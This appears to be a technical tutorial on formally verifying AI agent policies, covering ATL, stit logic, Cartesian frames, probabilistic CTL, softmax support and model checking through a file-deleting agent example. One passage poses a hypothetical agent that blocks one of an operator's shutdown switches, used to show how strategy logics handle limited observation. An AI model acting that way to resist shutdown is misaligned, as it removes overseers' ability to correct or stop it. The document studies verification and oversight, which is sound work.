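The middle column matters most to someone who has not yet built the policy. Hofmann and Claßen (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, start from a program that leaves some choices open and compute a policy that completes the program and meets a temporal goal however the environment behaves. One motivating example is a robot that serves coffee while customers can place new orders at any time. The environment can act any number of times before the agent responds.

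### The minimum and maximum probability

If the outcomes of actions are random rather than hostile, "guarantees" becomes a matter of degree. P_max(φ) is the highest probability of φ that any policy achieves, and P_min(φ) is the lowest. For the file agent starting in W:

| Event | P_min | P_max |
|---|---|---|
| data loss (F L) | 0 | 0.1 |
| completion (F D) | 0.9 | 1 |

Let x be the highest probability of loss from W. Deleting at once gives 0.1. Trying a backup can lead to a loss only if the backup fails, which has probability 0.2 and returns the agent to W. So x is the larger of 0.1 and 0.2x, which is 0.1. Deleting at once also gives the lowest probability of completion, 0.9. This minimum is so high only because the agent cannot wait in W. If it could, P_min(F D) would be 0.

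Every policy achieves φ with probability at least λ if and only if P_min(φ) ≥ λ, and at least one policy does if and only if P_max(φ) ≥ λ. For bad events we want upper limits, so the roles of P_min and P_max are reversed. Since P_max(F L) is 0.1, no policy has more than a 10% risk of data loss.

Policy 1 thus guarantees that the agent loses no data. It also completes the job with probability 1 if the backup service fails at random, but no policy can guarantee completion if the service is hostile.

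Each maximum in a list may need a different policy, so the agent may not be able to achieve them all together. For example, one policy avoids data loss with probability 1 and another finishes in a single step with probability 0.9, but no policy achieves both, because finishing in one step means deleting without a backup.

### Opponents and chance together

Probabilistic ATL covers models with both opponents and chance. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) uses ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥d φ to mean "the group C has a strategy such that, whatever strategies the others use, φ has probability at least d". Strategies may be random. In the two-switch example, an operator who tosses a coin at each step to choose a switch has an even chance of success each time, and so eventually shuts the agent down with probability 1. ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩≥1 F off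 is therefore true, although ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is false in ordinary ATL.

Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, give an example in which two companies share a river. At each step, each company either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. The river's water quality rises one level if both companies treat their wastewater and falls one level if neither does. If only one does, normal quality becomes high or low with equal probability, while high or low quality returns to normal with probability 0.25 and otherwise stays the same.

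If one company always treats its water, the river reaches high quality at some point with probability 1, whatever the other company does. But the first company has no strategy that keeps the river from ever reaching low quality, because the river does so with probability 1 if the other company always discharges.

To check such a formula, we can merge the group into one player and everyone else into another, and compute the highest probability that the group can enforce, as *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (2010) describes. The tool PRISM-games does this for a version of the logic with rewards and also generates the strategies. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) notes that PRISM-games can also analyse equilibria, in which the other players pursue their own goals rather than simply opposing the group. This is often more realistic than ATL's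 worst case, but the result depends on specifying the other players' goals correctly.

All of this assumes that players can see the state. Suppose the agent permanently blocks one of the two switches at the start, and the operator can't see which. Ordinary ATL still allows a strategy that presses whichever switch works, though the operator couldn't follow it without knowing which one that is. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore require a strategy to make the same choice in states that look the same to the player. An operator who has no memory and doesn't randomise will keep pressing the same switch, which may be the blocked one. An operator who remembers the last press can try the other switch. Berthon and colleagues allow strategies with this kind of limited memory, and require them to work even when every transition probability may be off by a small amount.

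### Stit logic: what an agent is actually doing

ATL can express that an agent has an ability, but not that the agent is using it. Stit logic, which philosophers developed to analyse action, has an operator for this ("stit" stands for "sees to it that"). Broersen's 2010 paper *CTL.STIT* combines a version of stit logic with CTL.

His formulas are true or false relative to a state, a history and the strategy that each agent is currently following. [A sstit]φ means that the strategies the group A is following ensure φ, whatever the other agents do. □φ means that φ holds whichever strategies all the agents follow, and ◇φ that it holds for at least one choice of strategies. With these we can write all three kinds of guarantee in one language:

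- [agent sstit]φ: the agent's current policy guarantees φ.
- ◇[agent sstit]φ: some policy guarantees φ.
- □[agent sstit]φ: every policy guarantees φ.

ATL's ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ corresponds to the middle formula.

Broersen wanted to express conditions on what agents are doing, for example that if agent 1 keeps a communication channel running, agents 2 and 3 can reach an agreement. He argues that ATL can express what agents 2 and 3 can achieve, but not the condition that agent 1 is keeping the channel running. He also gives the example of a door, which you can't open in ATL if anybody might be holding it shut on the other side. This is a very demanding idea of ability. Many rules also depend on what someone is doing, such as the rule that you must carry your licence if you are driving.

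Broersen translates "can" as ◇, which lets every agent's strategy vary, including the one that the conditional's "if" clause was supposed to hold fixed. ATL*, which extends ATL as CTL* extends CTL, offers another way to write the conditional. AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩(G connected → F off) means that the operator always has a strategy that leads to shutdown on every path where the switch stays connected. This is true in our original game, but the condition is on the path, not on the agent's intentions or strategy.

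CTL.STIT has other drawbacks. Broersen had no complete set of axioms for it. He assumes that no agent's choice of strategy can immediately take a strategy away from another agent, and that the agents' strategies together determine a single history. The second assumption leaves no room for chance unless chance is treated as an agent, and he notes that dropping it would change the logic. Under the operator's definition, agents also "see to" things that would have happened anyway. In state B, the file agent has only one action, which is safe, yet the agent "sees to it" that no data is lost.

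### Obligations for learning agents

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, often builds on stit. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use such a logic to constrain agents that learn by maximising rewards. Their example is a home-care robot that is rewarded for finishing its tasks quickly. People also expect it to follow norms, such as giving medication after breakfast except on fasting days. It would be hard to express all of this in a reward function, so they state the norms separately as formulas of probabilistic CTL, which replaces A and E with bounds on probabilities.

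In their logic, an agent ought to see to whatever holds when it acts optimally. The practical problem is to find the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy a formula such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without first entering a hazard". Their algorithm starts with a policy that makes this event as likely as possible. Then, in each state, it switches to another action if that improves the reward and keeps the probability high enough.

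The algorithm provably ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint and that no single permitted change improves, but a better policy may exist. In one test with six states, it stopped at a value of 26.03 when the best possible was 78.71. Occasional random changes helped it move past such policies, but for the harder type of constraint, at most 42 runs in 100 found the best policy.

Makarova and Abbas consider only deterministic policies that depend on the current state, because an optimal policy of this kind often exists. A constraint makes this less likely. Suppose the file agent should finish quickly, with at most a 5% risk of data loss. Deleting at once has a 10% risk, so a deterministic policy must back up in W to stay within the limit, and a run takes 2.25 steps on average. A policy that deletes in W with probability 4/9 has a risk of exactly 5% and takes only 1.625 steps on average.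 Considering only deterministic policies simplifies the search but excludes this better policy.

They acknowledge a more philosophical problem with how stit logic derives obligations from values, where the agent ought to do what leads to the best histories. Some norms may be impossible to express as a sum of rewards for individual steps. We would then need a logical formula to determine which histories are best, and once we have that formula, the values add nothing. Their algorithm takes the formula as given, and they say that the main theorem does not use the stit machinery, so the stit account explains why the constraint counts as an obligation but isn't needed to enforce it.

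### Cartesian frames: where does the agent end?

Both ATL and stit start with a list of agents. For an AI system, it may be unclear what belongs on the list. We could count a language model alone as the agent, or include the software that filters its tool calls. If the filter blocks deletions, the combined system can guarantee that no files are deleted, but the model alone might not be able to.

Cartesian frames, a framework by Scott Garrabrant, treat this boundary as one choice among many. A frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world a·e for each pair. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines the sets of worlds S that the agent can ensure:

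Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W | ∃a ∈ A, ∀e ∈ E, a·e ∈ S}

Here C is the frame and W is the set of all possible worlds. If we draw the frame as a table with the agent's options as rows, a set is ensurable when at least one row lies entirely inside it. The agent can prevent S if at least one row lies entirely outside it, and it controls S if it can do both. For two of the file agent's policies:

| | Backups work, deletion harmless | Backups work, deletion harmful | Backups never work, deletion harmless | Backups never work, deletion harmful |
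|---|---|---|---|---|
| retry the backup, then delete | done | done | unfinished | unfinished |
| delete at once | done | lost | done | lost |

The agent can ensure {done, unfinished}, meaning no data is lost, and {done, lost}, meaning the run ends, but it cannot ensure {done}. These guarantees follow ATL's pattern of "some strategy, whatever the others do", where each row is a whole policy.

Frames add the notion of control. An agent controls whether something happens if it can both ensure it and prevent it, which excludes anything that would have happened anyway. The file agent can prevent data loss but can't ensure it, so it doesn't control whether data is lost. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the example of an agent who can take an umbrella or leave it at home, and so controls whether it has one. If we add a possible environment in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born,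 the agent no longer controls anything, though it can still ensure the conditional "if there is no meteor, the agent has an umbrella".

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a paper for philosophers, also relates frames to one another. In its framework, a company can be described as one agent or as many, and an agent can be described, after it makes a commitment, as a subagent of its earlier self with fewer options.

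Frames have three limitations for verification. The columns have no probabilities, so an environment in which backups never work counts as much as any other, and we can't state that Policy 1 finishes with probability 1. Frames also have no built-in notion of time, so a nested property such as AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off has no direct translation. Finally, the tables grow quickly. An agent with two actions in each of 20 states has over a million deterministic memoryless policies.

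Like ATL, frames describe what an agent could do, not what it does, as the introductory post stresses. They also assume that the agent can choose freely, so they cannot be used to determine whether part of a physical system is an agent. Garrabrant tries to avoid this assumption in his later work on finite factored sets. The AXRP podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) presents this work as a way to model how choices and predictions depend on each other without taking belief or agency as basic.

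## What changes when the policy acts at random?

Policy 2 backs up first 99 times in 100, yet it satisfies the same CTL formulas as the file model with no policy. The same is true of almost any policy computed by a neural network, because of how the network turns its outputs into probabilities.

### Why training leaves the CTL verdicts unchanged

A neural policy usually computes a score, called a logit, for each available action. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

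π(a | s) = exp(z_a / τ) / Σ_b exp(z_b / τ)

Here z_a is the logit of action a in state s, and the temperature τ is a positive number. A lower temperature makes the policy favour actions with high logits more strongly. An exponential is never zero, so every available action has a positive probability as long as the logits are finite. Policy 2 corresponds to a gap of about 4.6 between the two logits at temperature 1. A gap of 20 would reduce the chance of a rash deletion to about two in a billion, but no finite gap would reduce it to zero.

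The induced Markov chain has an arrow from s to s′ if some action in the policy's support can lead from s to s′. If the support contains every available action, the chain has the same graph as the unrestricted model. The truth of a CTL formula depends only on the graph and its labels. Every memoryless softmax policy gives all available actions positive probability, so it satisfies exactly the same CTL formulas as the environment does without a policy. Training changes only the probabilities on the arrows.

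An untrained file agent that picks each of the two actions in W with probability ½ loses data on 5.6% of runs, while Policy 2 does so on about 0.12%. EF L is true of both, and no CTL formula distinguishes them.

So when a requirement covers all paths, as AG ¬L does, a softmax policy guarantees it only if every policy does, and training cannot change that. A possibility requirement such as EF D becomes too easy to satisfy, because it is true of every softmax policy if D is reachable at all, even if the policy almost never reaches D.

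Giving the policy a memory doesn't help if it still assigns positive probability to every available action after every history, because its tree of futures then has the same branches as the environment's. Language models are like this. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an unmasked softmax gives positive probability to every token, and hence to every finite text that the generation rules permit. The model can therefore produce a command that deletes the database, if the rules permit that text.

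Wu and colleagues also measured how much training can change a model while its support stays the same, by comparing language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On a hard graph-colouring task, a trained model called ProRL was right on its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model. With 2,048 attempts at each question, both models solved them all. Training also made some solutions too unlikely to find in practice. Over all the tests, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the original never solved within the allowed attempts, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Wu and colleagues therefore call a question accessible only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds some positive number ε. This is a more useful notion of possibility than EF, though someone has to choose ε.

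### What removes an action from the support

Some common ways of running a policy do set probabilities to exactly zero:

- Greedy choice always takes the most probable action.
- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
- Top-p sampling keeps the most probable options, adding them in order until their total probability reaches p.
- An action mask sets the logits of forbidden actions to minus infinity.
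- Rounding can do it by accident. In 32-bit arithmetic, an action's probability becomes zero if its logit is more than about 104 below the best one, at temperature 1.

Choosing actions greedily turns Policy 2 into Policy 1. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 does the same, because backing up has probability 0.99, which exceeds p by itself. With p = 0.995, both actions remain possible.

CTL verdicts can now differ between policies, but a tiny change in a policy's probabilities can also reverse them. At p = 0.95, a policy satisfies AG ¬L if its softmax gives deletion a probability of 0.049, but not if it gives 0.051. Top-k and top-p also select actions by their probability, regardless of what the actions do, so both keep the rash action if it is the most probable one. A mask is more dependable because someone has decided which actions to forbid.

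A proof can be much easier if the policy is greedy, meaning it always takes its most probable action. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) study how to retrain a policy for a new task while keeping it safe on the old one. They call an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if its most probable action is safe in every state where an unsafe action is available. The guarantee assumes greedy choice, because a policy that samples its actions might pick an unsafe one even where the most probable one is safe.

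Their certificate relies on the fact that if m actions are safe in some state and their total probability exceeds m/(m+1), the most probable action is safe. At least one safe action must then have a probability above 1/(m+1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions out of four, the total must exceed ¾, so a policy can meet this condition and still choose an unsafe action almost a quarter of the time if it samples its actions.

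In one test of the method, an agent must cross a small frozen lake without falling into holes. After ordinary retraining for a new lake, only 10% of runs on the old lake were safe on average. After retraining with the method, all of them were safe, as the proof guarantees. The proof does not cover a version of the same network that samples its actions.

### Probabilities instead of "all" and "some"

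If the agent is going to keep sampling, the specification has to mention probabilities. Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced probabilistic CTL (PCTL), with its bounds on probability in place of A and E, for this purpose in *A Logic for Reasoning about Time and Reliability* (1994). Katoen (2011), in *PCTL Expressiveness*, a lecture from RWTH Aachen, gives this grammar:

Φ ::= true | a | Φ ∧ Φ | ¬Φ | P_J(φ)

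φ ::= X Φ | Φ U Φ | Φ U≤n Φ

Here a is a label and J is an interval of probabilities. People usually write J as a bound, as in P≥0.99. The formula P_J(φ) is true at a state of a Markov chain if the probability that a path from that state satisfies φ is in J. U≤n is "until" with a deadline of n steps. F and G are abbreviations, as in CTL, and P≥0.99(G p) means P≤0.01(F ¬p).

Three formulas, all true of Policy 2 at W, illustrate the language:

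- P≤0.01(F L): the chance of data loss is at most 1%. The actual value is about 0.00125.
- P≥0.99(F≤4 D): the agent finishes within four steps with probability at least 0.99. The actual value is 0.991.
- P≥0.99(G P≥0.9(F D)): with probability at least 0.99, the agent always stays in states from which it has at least a 90% chance of finishing.

The last formula is a graded version of AG EF D, which Policy 2 fails. The inner part holds in W, B and D but not in L, where the chance of finishing is zero. The agent avoids L with probability 0.99875, so the whole formula holds.

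A PCTL formula is either true or false, so a policy that narrowly misses the probability bound gets the same result as one that misses it by a wide margin. In practice, engineers often leave out the bound and have the model checker compute the probability. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* calls this a PCTL query and notes that the computed probability determines whether each formula with the same path property is true, whatever its bound.

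### "With probability 1" and "on every path"

We could try to avoid choosing numbers by allowing only the bounds "above 0" and "equal to 1". This part of the language is called qualitative PCTL. The table compares it with CTL, using Policy 1.

| CTL | Policy 1 | Qualitative PCTL | Policy 1 | Relation in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF L | false | P>0(F L) | false | equivalent |
| AG ¬L | true | P=1(G ¬L) | true | equivalent |
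| AF D | false | P=1(F D) | true | PCTL formula is weaker |
| EG ¬D | true | P>0(G ¬D) | false | PCTL formula is stronger |

Katoen proves the first equivalence as follows. If a path reaches L, it does so after finitely many steps. The probability of taking those steps is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. Every path that begins with those steps also reaches L, so the probability of reaching L is positive. Conversely, if the probability of reaching L is positive, at least one path must reach it. The second equivalence follows by negation.

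The argument fails for the other two rows because only an infinite path can avoid D forever, and such a path can have probability zero. Under Policy 1, the path W, W, W, … is a counterexample to AF D, but it has probability zero, so it doesn't affect whether P=1(F D) holds. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues make the same point with a two-state chain in *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems*.

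For safety, then, "almost surely" is as strong as "surely". An agent that almost surely never loses data cannot lose data. Policy 2 can, so it does not meet this requirement. For completion, "almost surely" is the weaker requirement, and Policy 1 meets it despite the run on which every backup fails.

Chatterjee and colleagues also combine these readings with a choice of policy, which recovers two of the planners' categories. In a finite model, a strong cyclic plan exists when some policy reaches the goal with probability 1, and a strong plan exists when some policy reaches it on every path.

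Fairness explains why the two readings differ. Katoen uses a strong form of fairness, in which a path that visits a state infinitely often must also visit each of that state's direct successors infinitely often. The path W, W, W, … is unfair because it never visits B. In a finite chain, unfair paths have total probability zero, for the same reason that an endless run of failed backups has probability zero. Katoen shows that in such a chain P=1(F D) is true exactly when D eventually happens on every fair path.

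We saw that no CTL formula means "the agent eventually leaves B for good", but in a finite chain the qualitative PCTL formula P=1(F P=1(G ¬B)) is true exactly when this happens with probability 1. The formula is true of Policy 1.

Fairness refers only to which arrows exist, not to their probabilities. Hence, in a finite environment, whether a qualitative PCTL formula holds depends only on the graph. By the earlier argument about softmax policies, a trained policy and an untrained one satisfy the same qualitative formulas. To tell them apart, we need probability bounds strictly between 0 and 1.

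### Infinite chains

When there are infinitely many states, the graph alone may not determine whether an event happens almost surely. Suppose an agent starts with one task on its to-do list, and at each step it adds a task with probability p and otherwise finishes one. Whether the list will almost surely be empty at some point depends on p, even though the graph is the same for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

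Let h be the probability that it will. Either the agent finishes the task at once, or the list grows to two tasks and has to shrink by one task twice, each time with probability h. So

h = (1 − p) + p·h²

The probability that the list becomes empty is the smaller of the two solutions, 1 and (1 − p)/p. It is 1 if p is ¼ but only ⅓ if p is ¾. The chains for these two values have the same graph, so they satisfy the same CTL formulas. Katoen uses this random walk to prove that no CTL formula is equivalent to P=1(F p) in all chains.

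In a finite chain, if the goal always remains reachable, the chance of reaching it within some fixed number of steps is always at least some positive number, so the probability of repeated failure approaches zero. In the walk with p = ¾, the list tends to grow, and the longer it gets, the less likely the agent is ever to empty it. With probability ⅔ the agent never empties the list even though it always could, which cannot happen in a finite chain.

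Language models can have this problem with ending a text. After each token, the model has some chance of producing an end-of-text marker. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that a positive chance at every position is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to end with probability 1. It describes a model that can stop only at every second position, with probability 0.1 each time, and still stops with probability 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) constructs a network that can stop at every position but eventually does so with a probability of only about 0.702.

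Whether the text is almost sure to end depends on how fast the chance of stopping falls. If that chance is 1/(t+1)² after token t, the text goes on forever with probability ½. If it is 1/(t+1), which also approaches zero, the text ends with probability 1. Real systems cut the text off at some maximum length, so this problem mostly concerns the mathematical model. But once a policy's probabilities can get arbitrarily close to zero, the graph of possible transitions alone no longer determines what happens almost surely.

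### One task, a thousand tasks, endlessly many

For Policy 2, let x be the probability of data loss starting from W. The agent loses data in the first step with probability 0.001, and with probability 0.198 it is back in W, where the chance is x again. The other steps lead to B or D, from which no loss can follow. Therefore

x = 0.198x + 0.001, so x = 0.001/0.802 ≈ 0.00125

This is a quarter more than the single-step risk, because a failed backup gives the agent another opportunity to delete rashly. The greedy version of this policy is Policy 1, whose chance of loss is exactly 0.

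One loss in 800 runs may sound acceptable for a single batch of files. But a deployed agent does the job again and again. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one loss in n tasks is 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ:

| Tasks | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00125 |
| 100 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | above 0.99999 |

A loss becomes more likely than not at 556 tasks. Over endlessly many tasks its probability is 1.

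We can model repeated batches by letting D lead back to W, where the next batch is waiting, while L still ends the run. Every softmax policy whose choice depends only on the state then loses data with probability 1, however well it was trained. The fairness assumption that ruled out endless bad luck for Policy 1 also implies that Policy 2 eventually loses data, because a fair path that returns to W infinitely often must include a rash deletion that destroys something.

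*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves a more general result, which links a positive chance of staying safe forever to the existence of a set of safe states that the system, once inside, almost surely never leaves. For a single batch of files, D is such a set. In the repeating model, Policy 2 has no such set because it goes from D back to W, where it is at risk again.

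If a policy improves fast enough, data loss is no longer certain in the end. Suppose the chance of loss on task n is 0.00125/n². These chances add up to about 0.002 over all tasks, so the agent will probably never lose anything. If the chance is instead 0.00125/n, the sum is infinite and a loss is certain eventually, although it may take an astronomical number of tasks. The same mathematics applies to the stopping language models above, with the end-of-text marker in place of data loss.

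The figure of 0.71 also assumes that tasks fail independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. If a single random event, such as a bad configuration file, decided the outcome of all 1,000 tasks, the chance of any loss would fall to 0.00125, but the agent would then lose data on every task. The expected number of losses is 1.25 in both cases. Someone who can recover from one loss but not from a thousand would prefer independent failures, even though they make at least one loss far more likely.

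### Choosing a threshold and a horizon

It is generally hard to justify choosing one bound between 0 and 1 over a slightly higher or lower one, because someone has to work out how much failure the finished system can tolerate. Chatterjee and colleagues regard this as a reason to prefer qualitative properties where they are available. In their example of a randomised scheduler, one can simply require that every thread makes progress with probability 1. Qualitative answers also survive errors in the model's probabilities. If a rash deletion destroys something 20% of the time instead of 10%, Policy 2's risk doubles, but Policy 1's is still zero.

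Makarova and Abbas concede that such thresholds can look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive them from component failure rates and a wider safety argument about what is acceptable in a given use. This is persuasive for a pump or a valve, which has a record of failures, but less so for a new language-model agent, whose record is short and whose next version may behave differently.

Even so, we can work backwards from a tolerable risk. Suppose a company accepts a 1% chance of losing any data over 1,000 tasks. The chance of a loss on each task can be at most about 0.00001, and Policy 2 exceeds this by a factor of more than 120. If the policy deletes in W with probability d, its risk per task is 0.1d/(0.8 + 0.2d). To meet the limit, d would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 12,400. Dividing 1% by 1,000 gives almost the same limit and is safe even if the tasks aren't independent,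 since the chance of at least one loss is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

This calculation needed a horizon, the number of tasks or steps that the limit covers. Without one, P≤0.01(F L) is false for every full-support memoryless policy in the repeating model, so it can't distinguish a careful policy from a reckless one. Adding a deadline, as in P≤0.01(F≤n L), makes that distinction possible. Engineers can also limit the rate of losses per task, which stays meaningful however long the agent runs.

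A bound that works for a short horizon may be useless for a long one. Anisimov and colleagues criticize an earlier safe-retraining method because its bound on the chance of a violation grows with episode length until it no longer rules anything out. For example, a bound of 0.001 per step adds up to 1 after 1,000 steps.

A threshold also has to cover all branches of the tree together. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example in which chance leads to one of two states with equal probability, and in each state the agent can take a risky action that ends in disaster. The probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. The agent may take the risky action in either state if it would have acted safely in the other, but taking it in both makes disaster certain. Whether an action breaks the limit therefore depends on what the policy would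 have done on the branch that didn't happen, which a log of a single run doesn't record.

### Is a high probability a guarantee?

There are some practical reasons for calling it one. Heck and colleagues observe that absolute safety is unattainable in many settings, and that blocking every action with any chance of leading to a bad state, however small, may block most actions. An agent that works on the open internet could hardly do anything under such a rule. Even a probability of exactly zero applies only to the model. In the model, Policy 1 never deletes without a backup, but a memory fault in the computer that runs it might make it do so. Below some level of risk, the difference between a random policy and a deterministic one is negligible compared with all the other things that can go wrong.

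*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) proves that if a policy keeps a system safe forever with probability close enough to 1, then a nearby policy does so with probability 1. Policy 1 is such a neighbour of Policy 2, and the two behave differently on only about 1.2% of runs. A near-perfect probability of staying safe is therefore evidence that a small correction could remove the risk altogether.

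But "close enough" can mean extremely close to 1. Once an agent reaches a state where no policy can guarantee safety, the proof assumes only that the chance of a violation is at least dⁿ, where d is the smallest positive transition probability in the model and n is a number of steps. With d = 0.1 and n = 4, as in a model the size of ours, this is one in 10,000. With the same d and n = 100, it is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and no realistic threshold could be that close to 1.

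The argument against calling a high probability a guarantee is that it doesn't behave like one when people rely on it. Guarantees can be combined without loss, so if AG p and AG q are both true, AG (p ∧ q) is too. But two properties that each hold with probability 0.99 may hold together with a probability of only 0.98, and a hundred of them may never all hold at once. A probability also applies only if nobody is selecting the bad cases. An attacker who can make the agent retry after every harmless response needs only one failure, and Policy 2 will produce one after about 800 attempts on average.

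Much of the disagreement goes away if the guarantee includes the probability. "Policy 2 guarantees that the chance of data loss is below 0.13% per task" is a theorem about the model, as certain as anything proved in CTL, while "Policy 2 guarantees that no data is lost" is false. Problems arise when a customer is told the second statement instead of the first, or when someone who plans to run the agent 1,000 times a day isn't told that the bound is per task.

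## How does a model checker decide these properties, and when can none do so?

A CTL formula can concern infinitely many infinite paths, but if the model is finite, a model checker can work from the transitions between states instead of listing the paths. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) gives an algorithm that labels each state with the parts of the formula that are true there. The algorithm starts with the shortest parts, so when it reaches the whole formula, it has already determined where each smaller part is true.

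### Labelling the states

AG EF D has three parts: D, EF D and the whole formula. The model itself supplies the labels for D, which is true only in state D. For EF D in the file model with all actions allowed, the algorithm starts with the states where D is true and keeps adding every state that has an arrow into the set:

- T₀ = {D}
- T₁ = {W, B, D}, because W and B both have an arrow to D
- T₂ = {W, B, D}, so the search is over

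Tᵢ contains exactly the states that can reach D in at most i steps. The set never shrinks and the model has only four states, so the search must end. L stays outside the set because its only arrow leads back to L.

For AG the algorithm removes states instead. It starts with the states where EF D is true and keeps removing every state that has an arrow out of the set:

- V₀ = {W, B, D}
- V₁ = {B, D}, because W has an arrow to L
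- V₂ = {B, D}

So AG EF D is true at B and D but false at W, where the agent starts. Under Policy 1, W leads only to W and B. The model checker then takes two rounds to add W to the first set but never removes it from the second, so AG EF D is true at W.

The set for EF D satisfies the equation

T = {D} ∪ {states with an arrow into T}

Such a set is a fixed point, because putting it into the right-hand side gives the same set back. The set of all four states is another fixed point, because L has an arrow to itself and so qualifies once it is in the set. EF D is the least fixed point, which the algorithm finds by starting with a small set and adding only states that have a route to D.

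For G, we want this kind of circular membership. EG ¬D is true in a state if D is false there and at least one successor is also in the set. Under Policy 1, the algorithm starts with {W, B, L}, removes B because it leads only to D, and stops at {W, L}. W stays because of its arrow to itself, which corresponds to the path on which every backup fails. The least fixed point would be the empty set, so EG is the greatest one. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh use the Knaster–Tarski theorem to show that both fixed points always exist. The theorem applies because adding states to the set on the right never makes the result smaller.

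The algorithm needs few rules. Katoen (2019), in *CTL Model Checking*, rewrites every formula so that EX, EU and EG are the only temporal operators left. For example, A[φ U ψ] becomes

¬E[¬ψ U (¬φ ∧ ¬ψ)] ∧ ¬EG ¬ψ

which means that no path loses φ before reaching ψ, and no path avoids ψ forever.

Clarke and colleagues also handled fairness, which CTL cannot express, by keeping the formulas the same but changing their meaning. A and E now cover only fair paths, which visit each of certain chosen sets of states infinitely often. The algorithm finds where such paths exist by looking for groups of states that can all reach one another and that include a member of every chosen set. For Policy 1, we could require a fair path to be outside W infinitely often. The group {W} has no state outside W, so the endless run of failed backups is not a fair path, and AF D becomes true.

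### What it costs

For each part of the formula, the algorithm does an amount of work proportional to the number of states plus the number of arrows. The total is therefore proportional to

(length of the formula) × (states + arrows)

For AG EF D and the file model this is 3 × (4 + 7) = 33 units of work. Doubling the size of the model doubles the time.

Checking an LTL formula can take time exponential in the formula's length, but Katoen warns that this does not necessarily make CTL faster to check, because some LTL formulas are exponentially shorter than any equivalent CTL formula. His example is the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once. A short LTL formula can express that no such route exists. If an equally short CTL formula existed, the labelling algorithm would solve the problem in polynomial time, which is impossible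 unless P = NP.

The larger difficulty is the number of states. Engineers usually describe a system with variables rather than listing its states. Each combination of values is a state, so n on-off variables give 2ⁿ states. Suppose the file agent handles each file separately, and each file can be in condition W, B, D or L. Two files give 16 states, 20 give over a trillion, and 100 give about 10⁶⁰, although each extra file adds only one line to the description. This rapid growth is called the state explosion problem. In 1986, Clarke and colleagues could check systems with several hundred states in seconds and expected the method to be useful up to a few thousand.

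*Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) describes whole sets of states by formulas instead of listing each state. With 100 files, "file 1 is in B" is true in a quarter of the 10⁶⁰ states, but the description mentions only one file. A symbolic model checker adds and removes states as before, but it works on these descriptions, which it usually stores as binary decision diagrams, a compact form of decision tree. It can handle enormous models if the sets that come up have short descriptions. Some sets don't, and their diagrams grow too large to handle.

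Bounded model checking considers only the first k steps. It encodes whether some path of at most k steps leads to L as one large formula of propositional logic and gives the formula to a solver. Any solution describes a path to L, which proves EF L. If there is no solution, L can't be reached within k steps, and if k is large enough to reach every state, L can't be reached at all. For larger models, engineers also use abstraction, which merges states.

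### Computing probabilities

To check a PCTL formula on a finite Markov chain, the model checker again evaluates the innermost subformulas first. For each probability operator, it must also calculate the probability that the operator's path formula holds from each state, then compare that probability with the bound.

To check P≤0.01(F L) for Policy 2, which deletes without a backup one time in a hundred, the model checker first uses only the graph. It searches backward from L and finds L and W, so B and D cannot reach L and have probability 0. It then looks for states that are certain to reach L and finds only L itself. That leaves W undecided. We solved its equation, x = 0.198x + 0.001, in the previous section and got x ≈ 0.00125, so the formula is true at W. A larger chain has one linear equation for each undecided state, and a computer can solve the system in polynomial time.

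Without the graph step, the equations could have many solutions. State D leads only to itself, so its equation would be x = x, which any number satisfies. The same circularity could have put L into EF D. The graph step also uses no arithmetic, so rounding errors can't affect its zeros and ones.

For an MDP without a fixed policy, the equation contains a maximum or a minimum over the actions. An example is the equation we used earlier for the file agent's highest risk of data loss:

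x = max(0.1, 0.2x)

One could compute the probability for every deterministic memoryless policy and take the best, but there are usually far too many. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) lists three standard methods that avoid this:

- Linear programming finds the smallest numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities, here x ≥ 0.1 and x ≥ 0.2x.
- Policy iteration starts with one policy and keeps improving it until no change of action helps.
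- Value iteration starts with a rough guess and applies the equations repeatedly.

If the path property is an arbitrary LTL formula, the model checker first converts it into an automaton that tracks how much of the formula a run has fulfilled. It then pairs the automaton's states with those of the MDP. The whole procedure takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

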